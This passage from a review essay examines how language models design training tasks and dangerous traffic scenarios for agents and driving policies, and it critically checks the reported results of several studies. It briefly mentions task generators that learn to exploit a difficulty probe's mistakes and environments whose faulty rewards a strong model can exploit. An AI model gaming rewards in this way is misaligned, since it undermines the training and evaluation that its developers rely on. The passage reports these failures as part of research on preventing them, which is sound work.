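| Untrained model as designer | 45.21 | 27.62 | 16.00 |
| Current checkpoint as designer | 51.67 | 33.14 | 18.67 |

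On puzzles with four or five robots, the agent did only slightly better with an untrained copy of the model as designer than with fixed random numbers. In its first design, the untrained copy made the obvious mistake of dropping the four largest grid sizes. The checkpoint kept all eight sizes but gave little weight to the largest, where the agent failed too often to learn much, and concentrated on those just below. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on a task makes a model better at diagnosing its own weaknesses at that task.

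This may be true, but the comparison favours the checkpoint. The researchers tried six versions of the design prompt with the checkpoint as designer and chose the one that led to the best results on the test benchmark. They then gave the same prompt to the untrained model, which might have done better with a different one.

### What the designer needs to know

All six versions of the prompt included the failure counts. The best also included general guidelines, a history of earlier designs and their results, and a note of how far training had progressed. Leaving the first round's random numbers out of the history worked better, because the model otherwise treated them as a recommendation and stayed close to them.

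Asking the model to summarise its reasoning for use in the next round made results worse, as the model followed its old explanation even when the new failure counts contradicted it. With some of the weaker prompts, the model also rewrote nearly all 24 numbers each time, including those for grid sizes that the agent already handled well, and performance at those sizes sometimes fell.

Describing the training method in more detail did not help either. When the prompt included the learning algorithm, the reward and the main technical settings, the final score with three robots dropped from 51.67% to 38.83%, below the score for fixed random numbers. Chen and colleagues think the extra detail distracted the model from the failures. But such a large drop from a few extra lines could also come from large variation between training runs, which the study does not report.

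*From Trainee to Trainer* says in its list of contributions that the small model outperformed large commercial models as environment designers, but its results include the commercial models only as solvers. Without any training on the task, GPT-5.4 solved 32.50% of the three-robot puzzles and Kimi K2.5 solved 46.17%. A small model that has practised a puzzle can beat a large one that hasn't, but this doesn't show which would design better practice. The list also mentions carefully designed curricula, though the only fixed curriculum in the results is the random one. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a stronger model, or a person with the same failure counts, would have chosen better numbers.

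### Rewarding a generator for the right difficulty

In Chen and colleagues' system, the model becomes a better designer only as a by-product of solving puzzles. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, train the generator directly. Their generator and agent both start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The generator writes variations of existing tasks, such as calling a program with the right arguments, and the agent attempts them. If the agent succeeds at k of n variations, its measured success rate is p̂ = k/n, and the generator's reward is

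R = exp[−β(p̂ − α)²]

The target success rate α is 0.5, and β sets how quickly the reward falls as the agent's success rate moves away from that target. With β = 10, for example, the generator's reward is 1 if the agent solves half the variations, 0.41 if it solves 80%, and 0.08 if it solves none.

This reward ranks tasks in the same order as learnability, because

p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)²

Guo and colleagues give another reason to prefer tasks of medium difficulty. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, each attempt changes the policy in proportion to r − p, where r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and p is the agent's probability of success. The average of (r − p)² is p(1 − p), so updates tend to be largest when p is one half. Their proof assumes that the update's other factor, which depends on the network, stays within fixed limits whether the attempt succeeds or fails. A large update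 isn't necessarily useful, though. Like learnability, the reward is highest for a task in which the agent can only guess between two identical drawers.

The preference for medium difficulty matters because of how these language models are trained. The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples several attempts at each task and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, a simple success-or-failure reward gives it nothing to reinforce. With eight attempts per task, the number Chen and colleagues used, this happens about 66% of the time when the agent's success rate on the task is 5%, but less than 1% of the time when it is 50%.

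After each round, the generator trains on its own recent tasks, with more weight on those with higher rewards. Training excludes any batch whose success rate was more than 0.1 away from the target. This filter probably affects training more than the weighting does, because within the range from 40% to 60%, the formula with β = 10 gives rewards between 0.90 and 1. The generator is essentially learning to imitate its moderately difficult tasks.

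A measured success rate can also be misleading. Guo and colleagues prove that the chance of ranking two kinds of task in the wrong order shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Their bound is loose, however, and for tasks with true success rates of 50% and 80%, it requires about 220 attempts at each to guarantee an error rate below 5%.

### What GenEnv's generator added

GenEnv's agent averaged 53.6% across five benchmarks, compared with 33.0% for the same model before training. Its ALFWorld score rose from 14.2% to 54.5%. These ALFWorld scores aren't comparable with those for EnvHarness, because GenEnv split each task into steps and scored each step individually.

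Most of these gains could come from training of any kind, so comparisons with other trained agents are more informative. On a function-calling benchmark, GenEnv's agent had a validation score 12.3% higher than that of an agent whose generator kept writing new tasks but was never trained. GenEnv's agent also scored 0.458, compared with 0.438 for an agent trained on a fixed set of tasks from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. That set was about 3.3 times the size of the original training data. Gemini received no feedback on the agent's performance, so this result favours adaptive tasks over fixed ones but doesn't show that a small generator writes better tasks than a large one with the same feedback.

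During training, the agent's success rate on generated tasks rose from 13.8% to roughly the intended range of 40% to 60%. Its answers were 49% longer by the sixth round, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that the tasks became harder. Length is a crude measure of difficulty, since models often write longer answers as they train.

GenEnv did less well when Huang and colleagues used its tasks to produce written advice for an agent. On unfamiliar ALFWorld combinations, the agent succeeded in 61.9% of tasks with this advice, 61.4% with advice from the original tasks, and 70.4% with advice from EnvHarness. Tasks of medium difficulty may be enough for reinforcement learning, which only needs a mixture of successes and failures, but written advice has to state a lesson, and that may require tasks that isolate a particular mistake.

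*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) directly compares rewards for the generator. One language model alternates between two roles. As the challenger, it reads a web document and writes a question with an answer taken from the text. As the reasoner, it has to answer without seeing the document. Before this training, Qwen3-4B averaged 35.8% on a set of reasoning benchmarks. The average rose to 40.7% when the challenger's reward was the reasoner's failure rate, and to 44.9% when the reward peaked at a success rate of 50%. The challenger also learned to write harder questions. An early copy of the reasoner answered 55% of the early challenger's questions correctly, but only 35% of the later challenger's.

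All of these rewards require the agent to attempt every proposed task several times, which is slow when each attempt means repairing a large program. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) replaces those attempts with a probe, a small predictor that estimates the result from a model's internal activity in a single pass. A generator can learn to exploit the probe's mistakes, so the method trains the next probe on tasks that the previous one rated highly but the agent failed.

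### Rewarding a generator for the agent's improvement

Medium difficulty doesn't guarantee that a task is relevant. A robot could spend months on moderately difficult mazes and get no better at finding mugs. *All Life is Problem Creation*, from 2025, therefore rewards the generator, or proposer, for how much the agent improves at the target task:

reward = performance on the target after training − performance before

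This reward, like Li, Li and Varakantham's marginal benefit, is zero for an impossible maze and averages zero for one that requires guessing, which GenEnv would reward in full. But it doesn't count memorising the practice maze as improvement, as marginal benefit does. The proposer can choose mazes that look quite unlike the target if practising on them helps. It did so in the experiments, and the agent learned faster by training on those mazes than by training directly on the target mazes. It also learned faster on mazes of other kinds.

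Before proposing any mazes, the proposer receives information about how the agent behaves in a small set of diagnostic mazes. Without this information, it would have to propose the same mazes for beginner and expert agents.

*AI-GAs* (2019) had already suggested rewarding the creation of environments where an agent makes progress and its earlier experience lets it learn faster than it would from scratch.

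As with marginal benefit, the difficulty is noise. If practice raised a robot's success in its target homes from 50% to 52%, detecting the improvement reliably would take several thousand test runs. Running that many tests is feasible in small mazes, which are quick to simulate, but much harder for an agent that needs an hour to repair a program. The reward's usefulness also depends on how well the target tasks represent real use, since a generator earns no reward for addressing a failure that never shows up in them.

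### Whether the generator shares the agent's blind spots

A language model that designs tasks may leave out the same possibilities it overlooks as an agent. For example, if it never considers locked drawers when looking for a mug, it may also never lock one when designing a task. This risk is greatest in the systems above, because EnvRigger uses the same model as designer and agent, Chen and colleagues use the same weights for both, and GenEnv starts both from the same model. A small navigation network trained from scratch is less likely to overlook the same things as the language model that diagnoses its failures.

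The loop provides some protection. If the designer adds a locked drawer, the agent's attempts will reveal that locked drawers defeat it, even if the designer didn't know this beforehand. The designer also reads records of real failures, including some it might not have predicted. Failures stay hidden only if neither the existing tasks nor the designer's changes happen to produce them.

The closest evidence that such gaps exist comes from research on software testing. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took programs written by language models that had passed a benchmark's tests, which were also largely written by a language model, and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own extensive tests. Of these programs, 20% of those for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones failed LeetCode's tests. Models also passed tests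 they had written much more easily than the official tests for the same problems.

However, the study also found that tests written by language models missed bugs in human code far more often than bugs in model-written code, because the models' mistakes resembled one another and the tests were suited to catching them. If the agent is a language model, a designer with similar habits might be good at finding common failures but miss unusual ones.

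Writing more tests doesn't close the gap if they all tend to miss the same things. Suppose each test has an average probability q of catching a given bug, and the results of different tests have an average correlation ρ. Ma and colleagues show that the chance of catching the bug levels off, however many tests there are, at approximately

1 − (1 − q)^(1/ρ)

With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, this limit is 65%. If the tests were independent, enough of them would almost certainly catch the bug. The formula was derived for random test inputs, but the same reasoning applies to a thousand generated houses that all leave the drawers unlocked.

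Using a different language model as the designer should help, but perhaps not much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even those from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

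Using another model can still add some variety. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities. Two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for answers from different models. All three studies measure whether models give the same wrong answers, which isn't quite the same as failing to think of the same scenarios.

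A model can also write problems that it can't solve. In *The Token Games* (2026), language models wrote puzzles to defeat one another. Opponents solved 55.6% of the puzzles, and in another 28.2% the model that wrote the puzzle gave a wrong solution. The remaining puzzles, about one in six, were valid and too hard for the opponent. A designer is therefore often a poor judge of difficulty and of its own answers. EnvHarness keeps the original success check, so it doesn't rely on the designer's answers, and it measures difficulty through the agent's attempts.

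Outside information may matter more than the choice of model. Liu and colleagues argue that a model that questions itself soon runs out of challenges because the challenger and the reasoner have the same knowledge. In one comparison, SPICE reached 43.9% when the challenger could read documents and 40.7% when it couldn't. Replacing the challenger with a fixed 32-billion-parameter model had mixed effects. Only one of four reasoners did better with it than with both methods in which a model wrote its own questions without documents. However, the larger challenger didn't learn during training, which may have held it back.

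Records of actual failures are another source of outside information. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) compared model-written and human-written tests for real bugs in Python programs. The model's tests scored higher on fault detection, but only when the model had information about the bug. Ma and colleagues likewise got better tests by showing a model both correct and incorrect human solutions. For a household robot, the equivalent would be reports of failures in real homes.

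There is little evidence from environment design itself. In Chen and colleagues' study, the checkpoint was a better designer than the untrained model, so sharing the agent's exact weights did no visible harm. But the designer only set 24 numbers and received a full count of failures, which left little room for a blind spot to matter. EnvRigger had more freedom, and by its third round on software tasks, the agent solved about a third of the training tasks on every attempt. Each change EnvRigger made to try to make these tasks harder either had no effect or made the task impossible. EnvRigger may have been unable to find the agent's remaining weaknesses, or there may have been none left to find on those tasks.

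Swapping the designer would help distinguish these explanations. If an unrelated model or a person could make the same tasks moderately difficult for the same agent, the original designer had missed a way to do so. Huang and colleagues tested four language models on software tasks, but each designed only for itself.

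## Generating dangerous traffic situations for driving policies

A household robot may fail because of where a mug is, but most danger on the road comes from other people, such as a driver who pulls out or a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. Researchers who test driving policies therefore mostly leave the road unchanged and vary what other road users do. They call the vehicle that the policy drives the "ego vehicle".

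Timing makes a dangerous traffic situation harder to generate than a scene with a hidden mug. The mug stays where the generator puts it, but a car that is supposed to cut in front of the ego vehicle will pass harmlessly ahead if the ego vehicle brakes early. A scenario must specify which road user causes the danger, what that road user does, and its exact path and speed. Language models are trained on many accounts of accidents, which helps them choose the road user and the action. Setting the path and speed is a geometry problem, and the systems below differ mainly in how much of it they leave to the language model.

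A policy may learn to avoid collisions in one generator's scenarios without driving more safely in ordinary traffic. Papers on this subject also often report relative changes as percentage points, or the reverse. A fall in the collision rate from 40% to 30% is a fall of 10 percentage points, but a relative fall of 25%.

### Changing the traffic as a whole

*Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Training with Language Model Integration and Critical Scenario Generation* (Tian, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) changes only the general mix of traffic. Its system, CRITICAL, trains a policy in HighwayEnv, a simple motorway simulator, using the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO. Each scenario is a list of settings, such as traffic density, the number of trucks, and how many drivers are aggressive, defensive or ordinary. The settings come from drone recordings of German motorways. After a batch of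 drives, the program picks out settings that are both rare and risky, judging risk by near misses. A small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, takes these settings and a record of the policy's failures and suggests new settings within realistic limits.

The researchers tested each policy ten times on each of 10 held-out settings. The policy with ordinary training crashed 89 times, the policy that practised more on risky settings crashed 81 times, and the policy whose settings also came from the language model crashed 61 times. If these are totals for the 100 drives, the crash rate fell by 28 percentage points, and the language model accounts for 20 of those points. This test is fairer than some later ones because its settings came from recorded traffic rather than from the language model. However, even the best policy still drove very badly, and Tian and colleagues don't report how much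 the results varied between training runs.

CRITICAL can fill the road with aggressive drivers, but none of them specifically targets the ego vehicle. The later systems select particular road users and make them dangerous.

### Describing a threat and assembling the code

*ChatScene* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024) aimed to turn short descriptions of traffic situations into Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenes that runs in CARLA, a widely used simulator of city driving. For example, a description might involve a car that brakes suddenly as the ego vehicle comes up behind it. Language models wrote the descriptions easily, but their Scenic code often failed to compile or called functions that don't exist, perhaps because there were few examples of the language to train on.

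ChatScene therefore assembles its code from tested parts. Scenarios vary in the dangerous road user's behaviour, the shape of the road, and that road user's starting position. GPT-4 wrote many short pieces of code for each of these three parts, based on published examples, and the researchers corrected them by hand. To build a new scenario, the model describes each part in a phrase, and the program retrieves the piece of code whose stored description is closest in meaning. In one resulting scenario, a cyclist stops in the middle of a junction and dismounts. In another, a car slows down to block the ego vehicle's lane change.

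The code leaves some numbers open, such as the speed of the dangerous car and the distance at which it acts. ChatScene samples these at random. After every ten simulations, it takes the values that led to collisions, computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and narrows the range for the next ten:

new range = [μ − σ, μ + σ]

The language model generates the events of a scenario, and a simple search finds the right timing for them. After simulating the scenario 50 times on one route, ChatScene keeps the two collisions in which the policy drove worst.

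ChatScene tested three driving policies, trained with PPO, SAC and TD3, in eight kinds of situation, such as left turns across oncoming traffic. Its scenes caused collisions in 83.1% of drives, compared with 67.6% for the best of four older generators that did not use language models. The advertised 15% increase is in percentage points, and the relative increase is 23%. ChatScene selected its scenes using the SAC policy, and against that policy it led its best rival by only about one point. Against the other two it led by 10 and 14 points, so its main advantage was that its scenes also worked on policies it had not used to select them.

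The 83% collision rate applies to the worst scenes found, so it doesn't show how often these policies would crash in normal driving. The policies also had very limited information about their surroundings. Each received only four numbers: the distance to the next point on the route, the vehicle's forward speed, how fast it was turning, and a signal for vehicles in front. A policy with these inputs probably can't detect a car approaching from the side, so some of the collisions may be due more to limited sensors than to poor driving.

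Zhang and colleagues then trained the SAC policy further on ChatScene's scenes from eight of the ten routes and tested it on the other two. Its collision rate fell from 55.9% to 4.3%, compared with 13.5% after training on scenes from the best older generator. The test included scenes from all five generators, so it did not simply favour ChatScene, but every scene was designed to cause a crash and none showed ordinary traffic. The researchers also trained a separate copy of the policy for each of the eight situations, so each copy was tested on the kind of danger it had practised. They report the best of several saved versions, partly because longer training taught the policy to avoid collisions by stopping.

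### Closing the escape routes

An ego vehicle may still have room to swerve away from a well-timed threat. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents ScenGE, a system that first generates a threat and then moves the surrounding traffic to make the threat harder to escape.

The language model in the first stage is QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason at length. It can draw on a small library of driving knowledge:

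- 27 traffic rules from official manuals in the United States, Germany and China
- 100 questions and answers from driving-licence tests
- 14 typical situations that precede crashes, from a report by the US road-safety agency

The rules and test questions describe what a careful driver does, so the model can invent someone who does the opposite. The report supplies patterns from real accidents. A user enters a harmless description, such as a car driving through a junction, and the program retrieves the relevant entries. The model then specifies the type, position and behaviour of one dangerous road user, the kind of road, and the state of the traffic lights. The program inserts these details into a prepared Scenic template and runs the result in CARLA.

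Suppose the model has invented a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck. In the second stage, CARLA adds ten ordinary cars and records their paths. ScenGE calculates which four of them matter most to the ego vehicle and the pedestrian, and adjusts 60% of each car's path, centred on the moment when that car has the most influence. In effect, it tries to reduce this quantity for each car:

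cost = 0.3 × distance from the ego vehicle + 0.2 × distance from the line of sight + 0.5 × abruptness of the car's motion

The paper presents this as an objective to maximise, but its explanation makes sense only if all three terms should be small. The first term brings the car close to the ego vehicle, which leaves less room to swerve. The second moves it towards the line between the ego vehicle and the pedestrian, where it blocks the view. The third prevents jerky movements. In the finished scenario, one car occupies the neighbouring lane and another hides the pedestrian. The cars follow their paths whatever the ego vehicle does, so a policy that drives faster or slower than expected may avoid the danger by accident.

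ScenGE's tests used CARLA, the same eight kinds of situation as ChatScene, and policies trained with the same three algorithms. Each generator supplied 800 scenarios. ScenGE's scenarios led to a collision 82.0% of the time, ChatScene's 75.1%, and those from the four older generators between 40% and 49%. Liu and colleagues report an improvement of 31.96%, which is the difference in percentage points between ScenGE and the average of the other five generators. ScenGE's lead over ChatScene, the only other generator that uses a language model, is 6.9 points. Both ChatScene and the older generators caused more collisions in ChatScene's own study than they did here, so collision rates from different studies aren't comparable.

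No single part seems to matter much. Removing any one of the three kinds of knowledge gave a collision rate between 77% and 81%, and replacing QwQ-32B with GPT-4o gave 81.3%. Adjusting the paths of two cars gave 80.3%, four 82.0% and six 78.1%. The researchers suspect that six badly behaved cars create visible chaos that makes the policy drive more carefully. They did not report results with no adjusted cars for these policies, so the contribution of the whole second stage is unknown. They did make that comparison for LMDrive, a driving system built on a language model. Its driving score was 87.7 without any threat, 83.7 with the dangerous road user alone and 80.4 with the adjusted traffic as well, but the scores varied by about 5 points, so the second drop could be due to chance.

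After further training on ScenGE's scenarios, the SAC policy had a collision rate of 3.1% on two new routes. The paper's text describes this as a 3.1% reduction, but the table shows that it is the remaining rate. The table lists 4.3% for ChatScene, and its figures for all five competing methods are identical to those in ChatScene's own paper. The researchers appear to have copied these results instead of repeating the experiments. If so, the policies may not have been tested on the same scenes, and the 1.2-point gap is weak evidence of which generator is better for training.

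ScenGE's retrained policy was not tested in ordinary simulated traffic either. The researchers tested it on 140 real recordings, chosen because they contained a hidden risk, such as a pedestrian waiting at the roadside. The policy's path was 21.7% closer to the recorded one than before retraining. But the traffic in a recording doesn't respond to the policy, so this test can't show whether the policy would have crashed.

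A trial with a real car is better evidence that the scenarios are relevant. The team staged two of them 15 times each on a closed road, using a test vehicle unconnected to the retrained policy. The vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian emerging from a hidden position in 11 of 15 trials, and failed to avoid the path of an accelerating scooter in 9 of 15, even though the team had limited its speed for safety. A human driver might also have failed some of these trials, but the study includes no human results for comparison.

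### Choosing the attacker and leaving its path to an optimiser

ScenGE and ChatScene generate new dangerous road users. *LLM-attacker* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model only to select the few vehicles in recorded traffic that could plausibly threaten the ego vehicle.

The model, a version of Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters, writes a function that scores every vehicle in a scene by how well placed it is to attack. The program tests the function in a simulator by measuring how often the chosen vehicles cause a collision. The model then reads the function and its success rate, suggests improvements and rewrites the code. This cycle runs eight times, with up to 11 attempts at each rewrite. Once the attacks succeed often, the model must first try adjusting the weights in the function, because a larger change could ruin a function that already works well. The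 search took 4.4 hours on average. The finished function picks attackers in any number of scenes without further calls to the language model.

A separate model, DenseTNT, forecasts traffic. For each attacker, it lists the paths the vehicle might take and the probability of each. In simplified form, the program chooses the path with the highest value of

P(path, given the traffic so far) × P(collision, given that path and the ego vehicle's)

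Suppose an oncoming car has a 0.6 probability of going straight, which would cause a collision 5% of the time, and a 0.1 probability of turning across the ego vehicle's lane, which would cause one 80% of the time. Multiplying each path's probability by its collision rate gives 0.03 and 0.08, so the program makes the car turn. A path that no real driver would take has a probability near zero, so the program rejects it even if a crash would be certain. The forecast therefore limits the attacker much as a cap on force limited Pinto and colleagues' adversary, although a plausible path can still lead to a collision that the ego vehicle cannot avoid.

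The program takes the ego vehicle's likely path from the policy's recent drives. As the policy learns to avoid one attack, the vehicle's path changes, which changes the next attack, even though the choice of attacker stays the same.

In one recorded scene, the ego vehicle turns left at a junction without a green arrow. A rule that picks the vehicle with the shortest time to collision chose a car entering from the right, and a formula based on the physics of moving vehicles, known as the kinetic field, chose a car in the next lane. Neither car could cause a crash. The language model's function chose the oncoming car, and this caused a crash.

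The tests used 485 traffic situations recorded by the self-driving company Waymo and replayed in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Against a policy trained with TD3, a single attacker picked by the language model's function caused a collision in 45.0% of situations, compared with 37.9% for the shortest-time rule and 22.1% for a random choice. With two attackers, the rates were 50.8%, 45.4% and 26.9%, in the same order. With five, the function and the kinetic field tied at 54.8%, since the choice matters less when almost every nearby vehicle attacks. The function's lead of 5 to 7 points with one or two attackers may come partly from tuning, because the model had revised it repeatedly to raise the success rate, while the methods it was compared with were fixed formulas.

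The results after training are more impressive. Mei and colleagues trained policies on 385 of the recordings, with or without added attacks, and tested them on the other 100. The table gives the percentage of test scenes in which the policy crashed, averaged over three runs.

| Training scenes | Ordinary traffic | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 22.6 | 40.3 | 45.1 |
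| Plus two attackers chosen by the kinetic field | 19.5 | 31.1 | 37.4 |
| Plus one attacker chosen by the language model's function | 13.3 | 22.8 | 29.9 |
| Plus two attackers chosen by the language model's function | 8.8 | 18.0 | 23.8 |

The column for ordinary traffic matters most, because the language model's function also picked the attackers in the other two columns. In unaltered recordings, training with two attackers cut the crash rate by 13.8 percentage points, a relative fall of 61%. The policy still completed 75.4% of its route on average, compared with 74.5% for the policy trained on recordings only, so it did not avoid crashes by standing still.

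It is less certain that the language model caused the improvement. The kinetic field was nearly as good at causing collisions, yet training on its attacks lowered the crash rate in ordinary traffic by only 3 points. Those policies also completed just 62% of their routes, with wide variation between runs. Some runs may have gone badly for reasons unrelated to the choice of attacker, and three runs per method are too few to tell.

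### Editing a path directly

In each of these systems, an ordinary program computes the dangerous vehicle's exact path. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *VILTA* that this limits the variety of threats, because the program can only produce the kinds of movement it was built or trained to produce. In their system, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that handles both images and text, edits the path directly while the policy is training.

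The policy drives in CARLA among 20 cars on autopilot. When other cars come within a certain distance, the closest becomes the dangerous one, and a fixed table assigns it a manoeuvre. A car ahead in the same lane brakes suddenly, a car in the lane to the right cuts in, and an oncoming car drifts over the line or makes a U-turn. A program then draws a harmless path for that car, as a list of N points. Point i is a blend of two guesses:

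base path(i) = (1 − i/N) × current motion(i) + (i/N) × lane centre(i)

Here "current motion" is where the car would be if it kept its present speed and rate of turn, and "lane centre" is a point from the map. The path therefore begins by continuing the car's current motion and ends in its lane. Gemini receives an overhead view of the scene, the recent movements of both cars and the assigned manoeuvre, and returns an altered list of points. The altered path may be jagged or impossible to drive, so the program smooths it, blends its first part back into the base path, and has a simulated controller steer the car along the result.

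Here, fixed rules select the vehicle and the manoeuvre, and the model determines only how the vehicle carries it out. This is nearly the reverse of the division of labour in LLM-attacker.

Editing an existing path worked better than writing a new one. In 100 sampled cases, paths that Gemini wrote from scratch were varied but came no closer to the ego vehicle than the harmless paths did, while edited paths came closer and involved sharper steering and braking. The choice of method made little difference to training, however. In dangerous traffic, the policy crashed in 50% of drives after practice with edited paths and in 53% after practice with paths written from scratch, a difference well within the variation between runs.

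Chen and colleagues compared their policy with two others. VLM-RL uses a vision-language model to calculate rewards during training. Much like LLM-attacker, CAT trains on collision-prone paths from a traffic forecast, but it doesn't use a language model. All three policies were trained in one simulated town and tested in that town and two others. The table shows the average results across the three towns.

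| Policy | Crash rate, edited traffic | Crash rate, ordinary traffic | Collisions per km, ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-RL | 48% | 25% | 6.0 |
| CAT | 57% | 29% | 1.6 |
| VILTA | 34% | 21% | 4.8 |

The two rival policies, VLM-RL and CAT, crashed about twice as often in edited traffic as in ordinary traffic, which suggests how dangerous the edits are. In edited traffic, the crash rate of VILTA's policy was 14 percentage points lower than VLM-RL's and 22 points lower than CAT's, which the paper reports as relative reductions of 28.5% and 39.4%. But VILTA's editor controlled the dangerous cars in this test, and only VILTA's policy had trained against it.

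In ordinary traffic, the lead shrank to 4 and 8 points, and results for individual towns often varied by 10 points or more between the three training runs. CAT also had far fewer collisions per kilometre than VILTA, mainly because of one town. The results suggest that practice with dangerous drivers did not harm the policy's ordinary driving, but they are weak evidence that it helped.

The policy in the table was trained on one dangerous scenario for every two ordinary ones, which was too many. In the training town, it crashed in 50% of drives in edited traffic, compared with about 30% for policies trained on one dangerous scenario for every four, eight or sixteen ordinary ones. These other policies also crashed slightly less often in ordinary traffic. The study does not compare the language model with a simple program that carries out the assigned manoeuvre, so it is unclear whether the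 edits need a language model.

### Rewarding a hostile driver

A dangerous driver can also be a second agent trained to make the policy fail, like the opponents that beat KataGo at Go. Earlier researchers usually gave such agents the same kind of reward, such as one for winning, whatever policy they faced. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o instead writes rewards suited to the policy under attack. It proposes several rewards, a hostile agent trains briefly with each, and GPT-4o picks the most effective one to start the next round from. In three simulated motorway tasks, the resulting agents defeated the policy in 51% to 53% of attempts, compared with 33% to 41% for the better of two standard rewards. Extra training on the moments when a mistake by the policy would be most damaging raised the range to between 54% and 60%. In three simulated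 physical contests, such as sumo wrestling, the new rewards gained 6 to 9 points over the better standard one. Jiang and colleagues did not retrain the defeated policies, so the study shows a better way to find weaknesses but not whether the attacks help correct them.

### When the search stalls

Language models, like older search methods, can keep generating one kind of crash or get stuck on near misses. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses a second language model to address this. The Student, the small and cheap gpt-5-nano, writes scenarios in batches of ten. The Teacher, the more capable gpt-5-mini, gives the Student advice when progress stops.

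Every scenario has two hostile cars on a motorway in CARLA. Eight numbered regions, such as front left and directly behind, surround the ego vehicle. For each hostile car, the Student writes six pairs of numbers, each giving a speed and a target region for ten seconds of a one-minute drive. With this format, the Student doesn't need to work with map coordinates, and a program can easily check its answers.

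After each batch, the program checks the last ten scenarios. The search counts as making progress on collisions if at least 90% of the scenarios ended in one, or if that share has risen by at least 2 percentage points since the last time the search was going well. It counts as making progress on speed if the average time before a collision is at most 12 seconds, or has fallen by at least 1 second. If either kind of progress is missing, the Teacher reads the recent results and writes the Student one line of advice, such as to move one car in front of the ego vehicle while the other blocks the lane beside it.

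The main target was CARLA's built-in autopilot, which isn't a reinforcement-learning policy, and the researchers did not retrain anything. On average over two speed settings, 90.8% of Teach-to-Crash's scenarios led to a collision, compared with 79.1% for PAFOT, a genetic algorithm that searches the same regions, and 64.0% for ChatScene, which the researchers had adapted to the motorway. PAFOT found more collisions per hour of simulated driving than Teach-to-Crash (179 compared with 136), although its results varied a lot between runs. Teach-to-Crash found the most varied collisions, with about 404 distinct patterns per run.

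The paper uses an ablation to show what the Teacher contributes, and emphasises that more than 77% of the collisions came from scenarios written with the Teacher's advice. But the Teacher advised on about the same share of all scenarios, so this figure does not show that its advice made collisions more likely. The table below gives the figures for both speed settings.

| | Faster ego vehicle | Slower ego vehicle |
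|---|---|---|
| Share of scenarios written with advice | 77.7% | 89.6% |
| Share of collisions from those scenarios | 77.3% | 89.4% |
| Collision rate without advice | 92.6% | 91.8% |
| Collision rate with advice | 90.8% | 90.3% |

Scenarios written with advice were slightly less likely to cause a collision than those written without it. The advice may still have helped, because the Teacher steps in only when the search is going badly, and the collision rate might have fallen further without its advice. Both groups also come from the same runs, so scenarios written without advice may have benefited from earlier advice through the record of recent results that the Student reads.

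The average time before a collision was 17 to 19 seconds, well above the target of 12, so the search could avoid calling the Teacher only by continuing to shorten that time. This probably explains why most scenarios came with advice from the Teacher.

Ghazal and colleagues acknowledge that their ablation doesn't isolate the Teacher's effect or separate it from the effect of using a more capable model. They also didn't measure whether the advice made the collisions more varied, which was one reason for having a Teacher. To find out, they would need to run the Student alone from start to finish, and to compare the Teacher-Student pair with a single copy of gpt-5-mini that writes every scenario and reads the same results.

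## Removing scenarios that are broken or impossible

A crash counts against a driving policy only if the scenario gave the policy a fair chance. If a generated car swerves into the ego vehicle's side from a metre away, every policy crashes, so the crash doesn't reveal a weakness in the policy being tested. A fair scenario has to run, respect the physical and logical limits of its world, leave at least one policy a way to succeed, and check success correctly. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines a correct environment in almost the same way.

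*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to design and program small text-based worlds on 100 themes, at about $4 each. Of these worlds, 90 ran, 87 could also produce valid levels, and 65 passed a final test of their rewards. In that test, a weak and a strong language model played each world, and the researchers discarded it if the weak model consistently scored higher, because the rewards probably had little to do with skill. The test misses faulty rewards that a strong model exploits better than a weak one. People had revised 25 of the themes before the model programmed the worlds, mostly to remove contradictory rules, and 80% of those worlds passed all three checks, compared with 60% of the others.

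### Running the scenario

The quickest check is to run the scenario briefly. This catches crashes and code that doesn't compile, which are common when a model writes in a language that was rare in its training data. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) reports a test on 100 driving scenarios in Scenic, the language that ChatScene used. About 90% of the programs compiled when the prompt included worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, compared with 9% without such help.

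Other models can find and repair many of these errors. *SCALECUA* (2026) generates computer tasks for agents, along with Python functions that grade them. When it used fixed rules, a reviewing model and a repairing model, 94.5% of the grading functions executed. Removing the reviewer lowered this rate by 32.2%, removing the repairer by 16.4%, and removing the rules by 8.3%. But a grading function can execute and still give full marks for an empty file, and a house can load without an error even though the mug is in a sealed room.

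### Physical and logical limits

A second check compares the scenario with explicit rules. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) uses a language model to write variations on known failures of driving software. The model's descriptions may contain invalid coordinates, unsupported settings or implausible positions, so before each simulation a program checks the scenario file's format, the placement of the road users and whether the ego vehicle can carry out its mission.

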